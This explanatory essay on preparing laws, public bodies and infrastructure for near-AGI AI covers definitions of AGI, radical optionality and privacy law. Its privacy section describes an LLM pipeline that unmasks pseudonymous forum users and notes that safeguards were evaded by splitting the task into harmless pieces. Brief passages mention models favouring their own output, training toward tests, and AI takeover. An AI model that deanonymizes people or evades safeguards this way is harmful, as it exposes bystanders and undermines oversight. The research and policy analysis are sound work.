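# Preparing laws and institutions for advanced AI before AGI

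## What is advanced AI short of AGI, and what would it mean to prepare for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Researchers and companies define it differently and disagree about whether it already exists. The most capable systems of late 2026 beat experts at many tasks but fail at enough others that they cannot replace people in all kinds of work. Near-AGI is shorthand for such systems. Employers already use AI to screen job applicants, customers let it act on their accounts, and the data centers that run it strain power grids.

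Preparing for advanced AI means putting laws, public bodies and physical infrastructure in place for these systems and for the stronger ones that may follow. Much of that work takes years, which is one reason to start before AGI arrives. If a government waited and tied its plans to the arrival of AGI, its officials would have to decide when AGI had arrived, and their answer would depend on which of the leading definitions they used.

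### Four definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures a system by the economically valuable work it can do and leaves aside how it works inside. It is demanding because the system must do better than people with little supervision, and "work" arguably includes physical labor. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis from a future AGI toward present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

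*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It grades systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). Performance runs from "No AI" through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Exceptional to Superhuman. A "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Physical tasks do not count. On this scale, the chatbots of September 2023 were Emerging AGI, and OpenAI's threshold corresponds to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

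In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, described AGI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as a system that "exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". By this definition, a system that lacks even one of those capabilities is not AGI. Hassabis thought AGI was probably a few years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that he later narrowed the forecast to two or three years.

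Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, needed a threshold that governments could plan around. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, they chose AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the AI only has to match people, not outperform them, and doesn't have to do physical labor. They considered it plausible that such systems would appear between 2030 and 2040, or sooner.

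### What the systems of late 2026 can and cannot do

Some of the strongest results come from science and mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems.

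Ordinary paid work has proved harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. The score is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a forerunner of Fable 5.2. That was roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

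Even a perfect score would not show that AI can do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects in this index and two similar ones come with clear instructions and most of what is needed to finish them. A working designer also has to find out what the client wants and notice when the brief is wrong.

To test models on something closer to a real job, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, the two leading models averaged 65% on the grading rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at about 82%. Yet none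 of the six models in that test met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research they reused existing ideas, stuck with first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. The percentages may not carry over to a law firm or a hospital, because the tasks come from one small organization that graded them by its own standards. But in those workplaces too, a model could probably get most of a task right and still fall short of what is expected of an employee.

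Part of the explanation is how people test AI. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models toward the test. Another part is the data that models learn from. Negele and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" to describe how AI excels where data is clean and plentiful, as in coding and formal mathematics, but struggles with messy problems and unwritten know-how. Performance also varies between technical fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model has the record score for mathematics but trails an Anthropic model at programming.

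*How I Approach AI Policy*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, attributes the gap between the models of 2025 and AGI to two missing abilities: acting sensibly toward a goal over long periods, and learning from experience in a lasting way. Instead of learning this way, current models mostly rely on written notes about earlier sessions.

### One model, several verdicts

Claude Fable 5.2 is a good test case for the definitions because an outside user tried it with AGI in mind. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) takes AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his attention a month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and designed a service to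 tell equipment sellers which park and water projects were coming. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the business opened because he worried that the business would take customers' money and deliver something poor, so the test does not show whether the model could have run it.

A second task was to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The scholarship held up when Mollick checked it, but the first version was joyless and the second childish, and the model identified neither fault until he pointed it out. He judged the model "almost" AGI.

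The other definitions divide over the same model:

| Definition | What a system must do | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Reach the middle of the range of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Arguable, since there is no agreed set of tasks to test it on |
| Negele and colleagues | Match people at most economically useful cognitive work | Not yet, going by Epoch's tasks |
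| OpenAI, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No, and physical work widens the gap |
| Hassabis | Have every cognitive ability of the brain | No, since it still misjudges the quality of its own work |

Some people say that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that handling many topics and tasks is not enough when the answers are unreliable. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

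Better tests would narrow this dispute but not end it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also from Google DeepMind, wrote that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and that this risks hindering responsible governance. They proposed measuring AI against human cognitive abilities one by one. But someone who cares about scientific discovery and someone who cares about office jobs could accept every measurement and still disagree about which systems count as AGI. Negele and colleagues expect experts to go on disagreeing until AI is superhuman in all areas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted much the same in a 2024 interview, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

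AGI is therefore a poor trigger for a law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for using specific dangerous capabilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a model could fail to qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes, yet still be a national security problem. European lawmakers have also avoided the term. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover any model that shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, which Negele and colleagues describe as a much lower bar than AGI.

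### Why deployment matters as well as capability

Morris and colleagues defined AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because under a definition that required deployment, a legal ban on AI doctors would count as a technical failure. Their definition makes sense for measuring research progress, but lawmakers also need to know where a system is used, because much of the harm and most of the benefit depend on that.

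The same general-purpose model can put different people at risk, leave different evidence of harm and fall under different laws, depending on how it is used. If an employer uses it to rank job applications, it may reject one group of applicants more often than another without any of them finding out. Discrimination is a minor concern in electricity trading, but if many traders use the model to bid, their bids may all move together and shift prices faster than the market's supervisors can react. If a police force uses it to search case files for suspects, a mistake could put someone in jail, and a defense lawyer will want to know why the search returned their client's name.

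Many AI laws separate the developer, which builds a system, from the deployer, which uses it on customers, workers or citizens. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test for dangerous abilities before release, but it usually knows little about a particular employer's applicants or a particular town's police records. The deployer has that knowledge but can rarely look inside the model. Rules that put every duty on one of them will miss problems that only the other can see.

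Deployers can also change the risk without changing the model. A post on Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology site, describes a customer-service assistant that begins by drafting replies for an employee to check. The company then gives it access to customer histories, later lets it issue refunds, and finally has it plan and carry out sequences of actions. Its name and stated purpose stay the same. Approval at the drafting stage would be very weak evidence that the later assistant is safe.

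### What preparation consists of, and who does it

Negele and colleagues judge a government's preparedness by its awareness of AI progress, its economic leverage and the robustness of its policies. Those criteria work for assessing a continent, but a list of things to do is easier to organize by sorting preparations into rules, public bodies and physical infrastructure.

Rules include statutes, regulations, court decisions and contracts. Legislatures write broad duties, and regulators fill in the details, such as what a test report must contain. Courts apply older law on negligence or discrimination to cases that legislators did not foresee, often before any new statute exists. Companies also make rules through their contracts and by limiting what an AI agent may do without approval.

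Public bodies need people who understand AI systems, legal access to those systems and the authority to act on what they find. Some of these bodies would be new, such as the US standards body Hassabis proposed to test the most capable models before release. An existing employment or energy regulator may need only a few engineers and a clearer mandate. Legislatures control the budgets of both new and existing bodies, so a body can formally exist long before it has the funding to do much.

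Physical infrastructure includes power plants, transmission lines and secure computers for testing. Grid operators and utilities do much of this work, usually with a regulator's approval. This kind of preparation is the slowest to adjust. Negele and colleagues explain that a company going from 1,000 AI chips to 10,000 may only have to buy servers, but going from 100,000 to a million may require new power plants.

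Legal requirements, expert staff and computers depend on one another. A legal duty to have models tested does little if the agency has nobody who can interpret the results, and the agency's experts cannot run their own tests without computers.

### How far a measure has got

It helps to identify which of five stages an AI policy measure has reached: proposed, adopted, in force, enforced, or shown to work. People announcing AI policy tend to present a bill, a law and a result as the same kind of achievement.

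Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill that would require large landlords to publish each year how often the software they use to score rental applicants wrongly rejects someone. The measure is then proposed. It is adopted once the legislature passes it in May and the governor signs it, and it is in force when its duties begin the following January.

A count of the country's AI laws would include this one, but the legislature gave the housing department no money to enforce it. The department has no list of landlords who use the software and no staff who could check an error rate. After two years, a few landlords have published figures, the rest have ignored the law, and the department has not opened a case.

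The law would count as enforced only if officials inspected landlords and fined those who broke it or ordered them to comply. Enforcement would not show that the law works, because every landlord might publish an error rate and keep using the same software. A fall in wrongful rejections would be evidence that it works, provided the same fall did not happen in comparable states without the law. The stages apply to other measures with small changes. For a testing agency, being in force means that it has opened, and being enforced means that it uses its powers. New York City's law on hiring software shows that the gap between being in force and being enforced also occurs in practice.

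## Why act before AGI arrives, and how can anyone choose measures under such uncertainty?

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, nobody can show enough harm to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

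AI presents both sides of the dilemma at once. Employers and police forces already rely on it, so some uses are becoming hard to change, but nobody knows what AI systems will do in 2030.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson, a professor of environmental law, finds the dilemma real but less absolute than it sounds. A government needs both knowledge of a risk and the legal and practical means to reduce it, and Parson argues that plenty of one can sometimes make up for a shortage of the other. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road, but they understood exhaust gases well enough to reduce the pollution later. They could not calculate the odds of a rare disaster with nuclear reactors or airliners. But the operators were few and competent, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle, so engineers could build in several layers of backup.

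Parson groups AI with technologies whose single name covers many different abilities. A rule aimed at "AI" may therefore burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The harm also depends heavily on how people choose to use the technology. Control is easier in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, as is the case with airliners. The users are far more numerous and harder to supervise.

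Parson concludes that governments will have to adopt some controls before they understand the risks, so they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect those controls later. Collingridge gave similar advice. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring choices whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred the option with low fixed costs. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies.

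### Two simple answers and their weaknesses

Permissionless innovation means letting people build and sell new technology without asking permission first. Its best-known advocate in AI policy is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, who calls the alternative the "mother, may I" approach in the institute's *Weekend Interview*. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

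History gives this view some support. The US government largely left the early internet alone, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, judge that this worked better than its early attempt to regulate home taping through the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Thierer also told Congress in 2025 that over-regulation had "decimated" Europe's digital technology sector. This is weaker evidence, because Europe and the United States differ in much besides regulation. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for Thierer's view but accept that regulation may not be the main cause.

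The best objection to waiting is that some threats become visible only after they cause damage. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons and wait to see what happened. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats also assumes that somebody in government can recognize them. A model that can find unknown flaws in banking software, for example, looks like any other product until someone competent tests it.

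The precautionary principle puts the burden of proving safety on the innovator. Its strictest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until the innovator meets that burden. No developer could do so for the most advanced AI, so the strict form amounts to a ban. The EU uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Some scholars defend the strict form only where the possible harm is something like human extinction, arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit.

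But forbidding a technology can also kill people. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010. The country's one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is projected to cause no deaths. To the extent that fear of reactors kept utilities burning coal, that fear caused deaths. Winter and Bullock add that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and that a ban in democracies would leave authoritarian states free to continue developing it. This last point is a stronger objection to a national ban than to an international one.

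### The case for radical optionality

Both answers commit a government before it knows what it is dealing with. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that it should hold off on heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well. They call this radical optionality. Optionality is the ability to act well later, gained by building capacity now without yet deciding how to use it. Their argument has four premises.

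The first premise, stated without a defense, is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only some possibility within about 15 years, which is easier to accept.

It is also deeply uncertain what such systems will do and how best to govern them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had the bill become law, its threshold would have been out of date almost immediately.

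Expert advice also changes quickly. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney recalls that two or three years ago AI safety researchers wanted developers to train models on safety research so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The same research can teach models to evade safeguards, so the emerging view is now the opposite, and a law requiring such training would have locked in a mistake.

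The third premise, that a technology with serious military uses will need some government oversight, is now easy to accept. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

Supporters of early action argue that the capacity to oversee advanced AI takes years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

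Based on these premises, they propose reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and more expert staff. Regulators, rather than statutes, would define which models a rule covers, so that the definition could keep up with the technology. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach to replace them.

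The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is its budget. They would have governments spend almost without limit on measures that do not hold back innovation. They argue that even if there were a 95% chance that the money was wasted, a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would repay it many times over. This calculation leaves out the chance that a measure makes things worse. If a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is zero. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but these are often hard to identify in advance.

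### Does capacity really take years to build?

Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible, lawful powers all take years, though they do not measure how many. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a similar finding from several lines of research on AGI, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

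A frightened government can move fast, as the United States did after Sputnik. Watney notes that within a year of the Soviet satellite's launch, the country had created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a national program of education funding. But NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, so some of that speed came from capacity the country already had. Arms control was much slower, with a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere coming 18 years after Hiroshima.

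The premise therefore holds better for laboratories and experienced staff than for legal powers, which a legislature can grant in weeks if it is alarmed enough. The powers it grants will depend on which ideas are ready. Watney, who heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wants carefully checked proposals and draft legislation prepared in advance. Without them, he expects panic, symbolic laws or rules written by industry. Drafting is among the cheapest forms of capacity because it needs a few knowledgeable lawyers and no new agency.

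Another reason to start early is that AGI could damage politics before governments have to decide about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Leicht raises this worry in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. Mass layoffs of office workers could bring radical and badly designed laws, and countries without access to the best systems might feel cornered and start conflicts. Leicht expects most detailed superintelligence policies written today to miss the point, and would rather protect governments' ability to make sensible decisions when they know more.

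### Does it cost innovation almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would barely burden AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. Their best evidence is a rule, proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report safety test results and security measures. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. AI companies that commented on the proposal asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea.

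Before sending the email, someone has to run the tests and write up the results, although the leading developers already do much of this. The rule never took effect, so its real cost is unknown.

Calling the burden "negligible" is fair for simple reporting, but less so as measures get more demanding, and it describes detailed safety mandates poorly. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more burdensome than reports, that reporting duties could become onerous, and that overly broad whistleblower protection might help employees take trade secrets. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's experience of setting its own safety rules. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, items of little importance would likely take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks would be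 missing from the list. The percentage is an impression rather than a measurement, but such mistakes would be harder to fix in law, because a statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

### Powers that exist may get used

Libertarians have a different objection. In Bullock's version, a government given the capacity to regulate may see a need for regulation where there is none. An agency with staff and legal powers has reasons to use them, and scandals bring calls for it to do so.

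Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that collecting information or testing models gives officials little power to abuse. They left wider emergency powers out of their program because of the risk of abuse. Bullock adds that AI companies may want a competent regulator if public demand for regulation surges, since the alternative could be hasty, clumsy rules.

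The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a hard case for Winter and Bullock's reply. They write that the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They count White House supervision among the safeguards, but it helps little when the executive branch itself abuses these powers, so Congress and the courts would have to stop the abuse. Their reply works well for a body that can only test and report, but much less well for one that can shut down a model.

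### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose a government spends $50 million a year for three years to build an AI inspectorate, which costs $150 million in total. If a crisis comes after the inspectorate opens, its work prevents 20% of a $20 billion loss, or $4 billion. The inspectorate is therefore worth building if the chance of such a crisis is higher than 3.75% ($150 million divided by $4 billion).

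A mandate that brought the same benefit but cost industry $1 billion a year would cost $3 billion over the same three years, so it would break even only at a 75% chance of crisis.

The inspectorate's budget is of a realistic size. Watney estimates that about $84 million a year would pay for a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, capable of carrying out the Trump administration's AI plan. At that price the break-even chance would be 6.3%. Other changes matter more:

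| Change to the example | Inspectorate breaks even at | Mandate breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75% | 75% |
| The loss is $200 billion | 0.375% | 7.5% |
| The measure averts 2% of the loss | 37.5% | Never |
| Costs run for ten years before the crisis | 12.5% | Never |
| A 10% chance that the inspectorate leads to the mandate, with no added benefit | 11.25% | Not applicable |

The result depends mostly on the size of the loss and the share averted, and nobody knows either number. Someone who expects a $200 billion catastrophe can use the same calculation to defend strict rules now. But someone who thinks inspectors would find the danger and lack the power to act on it might put the averted share at 2%, and would then want a much higher chance of crisis before paying for inspectors. The last row accounts for the libertarian objection, and even a one-in-ten chance of a useless mandate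 triples the threshold.

Assuming equal benefits also favors the inspectorate. If the mandate prevented the entire loss, it would break even at a 15% chance of crisis and become the better choice above about 18%.

### Rivals to the optionality argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think people and organizations will determine the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They place themselves between a camp that expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and one that treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first camp predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, while the second replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are slow and ask how to make them faster.

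Institutional reform is therefore central to their program. So is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping models away from people who would misuse them or on making the models behave well.

Part of their evidence is a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. This supports their view that AI lags on open-ended work, but it is weaker evidence of how fast companies will adopt AI for routine work. If they are right about the pace, governments have more time than Winter and Bullock fear but also more to do, because hospitals, courts and drug regulators would need to change along with the bodies that oversee AI companies.

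Kapoor and colleagues criticize AI chief executives for ignoring such obstacles, but Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something similar for medicine. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept in place of slower experiments.

Amodei disagrees mainly with waiting. He thinks preserving options was right in 2023 and 2024, when the dangers were too vague for good legislation, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. He argues that this is no longer enough because Mythos Preview has shown that the most capable models are a real danger to cybersecurity, and he now wants binding rules, including mandatory outside testing.

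Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being enough, so the dispute is partly about whether it already has. They would regulate once the need became clear, but they offer no test for deciding when it is clear. Without one, a government could keep preserving its options until it was too late to use them. They mention a partial remedy, which is to write rules in advance that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Amodei runs a company that the new rules would cover and might also protect from smaller competitors. His evidence is stronger for cybersecurity risks than for the biological risks he thinks may follow soon.

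A more basic doubt is whether anyone can tell which measures would help. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, traces proposals through different scenarios and finds that few clearly do good. The few he is comfortable with include a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating AGI, with the power to summon the heads of AI companies. Another is a register of where powerful AI chips are and who owns them. A third is a plan for converting data centers so that they can run approved models but not train new ones, which would help the United States and China check that both were keeping to an agreement.

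Marsh lists five popular proposals that could backfire. One is limiting chip exports to China, which would slow the country's AI industry but encourage smuggling and domestic chip production. Another is making data centers secure enough to keep out foreign spies, which would protect models from theft but could also hide dangerous progress from the outside world. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, treat better protection against theft as an obvious way to preserve options. Marsh's doubts stem from his belief that a race between companies would very probably end with AI taking over. A reader who finds that unlikely would worry less about secret progress and more about theft. Even so, his method reveals side effects that a simple estimate of benefits and harms would miss.

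Other critics think the debate is framed wrongly. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it "a scandal" that a 1990s dream of a sudden leap to superhuman AI still shapes the discussion. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object that pursuing ever more autonomous machines concentrates power in an engineering elite and neglects AI that helps people work together. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) warned that lawmakers caught up in quarrels between rival camps could miss the real consequences of regulation.

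The worry is that an official who spends a year on superintelligence does not spend it on hiring software that is rejecting qualified people today. This objection is strongest against measures that help only if AGI arrives. It is weaker against a testing body that could also examine the hiring software, if instructed to.

### Three tests for a measure

One test for whether to act now is how long a measure takes to put in place. A government can usually wait if it could adopt the measure quickly once the evidence became clear. If the measure needs years of work, waiting may mean not having it at all. Marsh's plan for converting data centers would need a few thousand trained and vetted installers and auditors, whom no government could produce in the middle of a crisis. A long lead time also lowers the value of starting now. If half the danger came before the imaginary inspectorate opened, the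 total chance of crisis would have to be 7.5%, rather than 3.75%, to justify building it.

Another criterion is reversibility, which follows from Collingridge's advice about correctable mistakes. A legislature can cut a testing body's budget or give a law an expiry date. A broad federal override of state AI laws would be much harder to undo. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a mistaken override could last for years. Too much reversibility is also a problem, since a new government may dismantle a useful institution just because its opponents built it. Watney suggests winning support from both parties at the start, so that later governments revise the institution instead of dismantling it.

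The last test is what the measure would be worth if AGI came late or never. A no-regret measure is worth its cost either way. Repairing software flaws that leave hospitals open to attack is a good candidate, since criminals already exploit them. The inspectorate would qualify too if its staff did at least $50 million worth of useful work in an ordinary year, such as finding faults in AI that public agencies already use. The plan for converting data centers would not qualify, because it would have little value without powerful AI and an international agreement to enforce. It could still be worth funding as insurance, but its supporters would have to estimate how likely the danger is and how much of the harm it would prevent.

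## Can privacy law cope with AI that infers, remembers and acts?

Privacy law is a promising no-regret measure, because people need protection against misuse of their data whether or not AGI comes. Europe and many US states already have regulators who enforce it. But legislators mostly wrote it with databases in mind, assuming that a company asks for particular facts, stores them and uses them for a stated purpose. AI systems can now work out facts that nobody gave them, remember months of conversation and act inside a user's email and bank accounts.

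### How privacy law works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is the model for many other privacy laws. It covers information about any identifiable living person. An organization needs one of six legal grounds to use such information. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without consent when it has a lawful aim, needs the data for that aim, and the person's interests do not outweigh its own.

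Suppose a gym asks new members about past injuries so that its trainers can plan safe exercises. The gym must tell them what it collects and why. Health data is a sensitive category under the GDPR, so the gym will normally need explicit consent too. Purpose limitation stops it from passing the answers to an insurer, and data minimization stops it from asking about members' finances. Members can demand a copy of their records, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the records deleted.

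Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human review and contest the decision.

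The reach of Article 22 depends on what counts as a decision made by a machine alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a bank employee's final click does not take the score outside Article 22. The same year an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed drivers automatically, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have also used their right of access to their data to defend their rights as workers. It reports a trade-union institute's warning that changes now before EU lawmakers would weaken employees' data rights.

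The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate federal laws cover areas such as health care, credit reports and the online privacy of children under 13. Twenty-two states had their own privacy laws by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Most of these laws let companies collect ordinary data by default, and consumers must opt out if they don't want it sold or used for targeted advertising.

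### Facts that nobody disclosed

People can decline to tell a company their religion, but they cannot easily stop a model from inferring it from their purchases or writing. That inference is still personal data under the GDPR. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact must be protected as sensitive data. The case concerned a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal sexual orientation. California law also treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a consumer's profile.

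The law, then, formally covers inference, but companies give notice and obtain consent when they collect data, before anyone knows what a model will infer from it. The court's ruling is also hard to apply to a capable model, because almost any long run of messages contains clues about the writer's health or politics. A strict reading would make nearly all personal writing sensitive data.

Pseudonyms also protect people less than they once did. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. A model summarized each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers before giving the summary to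 an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Another test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and apparently identified nine. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain.

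To find out what the language models contributed, Lermen and colleagues also built a version with separate steps. A model extracts clues from a person's posts, and software searches for profiles with similar content. A model then compares the best candidates and rates its confidence, so an attacker can discard weak guesses. When the researchers required 99% of guesses to be right, an older technique, first used to unmask Netflix users from their film ratings, linked 0.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. The search step alone linked 4.4%, and adding the comparison step raised this to 45.1%. The full system did much worse at linking people's accounts across Reddit's film communities, finding only 2.8%.

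The 67% figure probably overstates the danger to careful people. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. But they expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks, which could put bystanders at risk. The agent named the wrong person in 25 of the 338 cases, or about 7%. If it could find only 5% of careful users and still named the wrong person 7% of the time, nearly 60% of the people it named would have nothing to do with the account.

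Privacy law offers little help against this attack. The attack uses public posts, and most US state laws exempt information that people have made public. The GDPR has no such general exemption, but it does not cover purely personal or household activity, and a regulator would struggle to find a stalker who had spent only $4 on the attack. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could always have used the same clues, and models mainly make the work cheap. Safeguards in the models may stop some attempts, but an earlier researcher got around them by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces.

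### Long memories and the sale of Character.AI

An assistant is more useful if it remembers earlier conversations, but this memory is hard to reconcile with purpose limits and data minimization. If the purpose of the memory is to help with whatever comes up later, almost any detail might turn out to be relevant.

Deletion is also less complete than it looks. When a user deletes a chat, a note that the assistant wrote about it may remain. If the company has trained a model on the chat, deleting the chat does not undo the training. Europe's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a right to deletion might extend to the model. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the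 duty lasted until September.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a failed company's stored conversations can be put up for sale. Its users chat with AI characters, often for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general reserved the right to object to any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop a planned auction of the platform and its users' chats.

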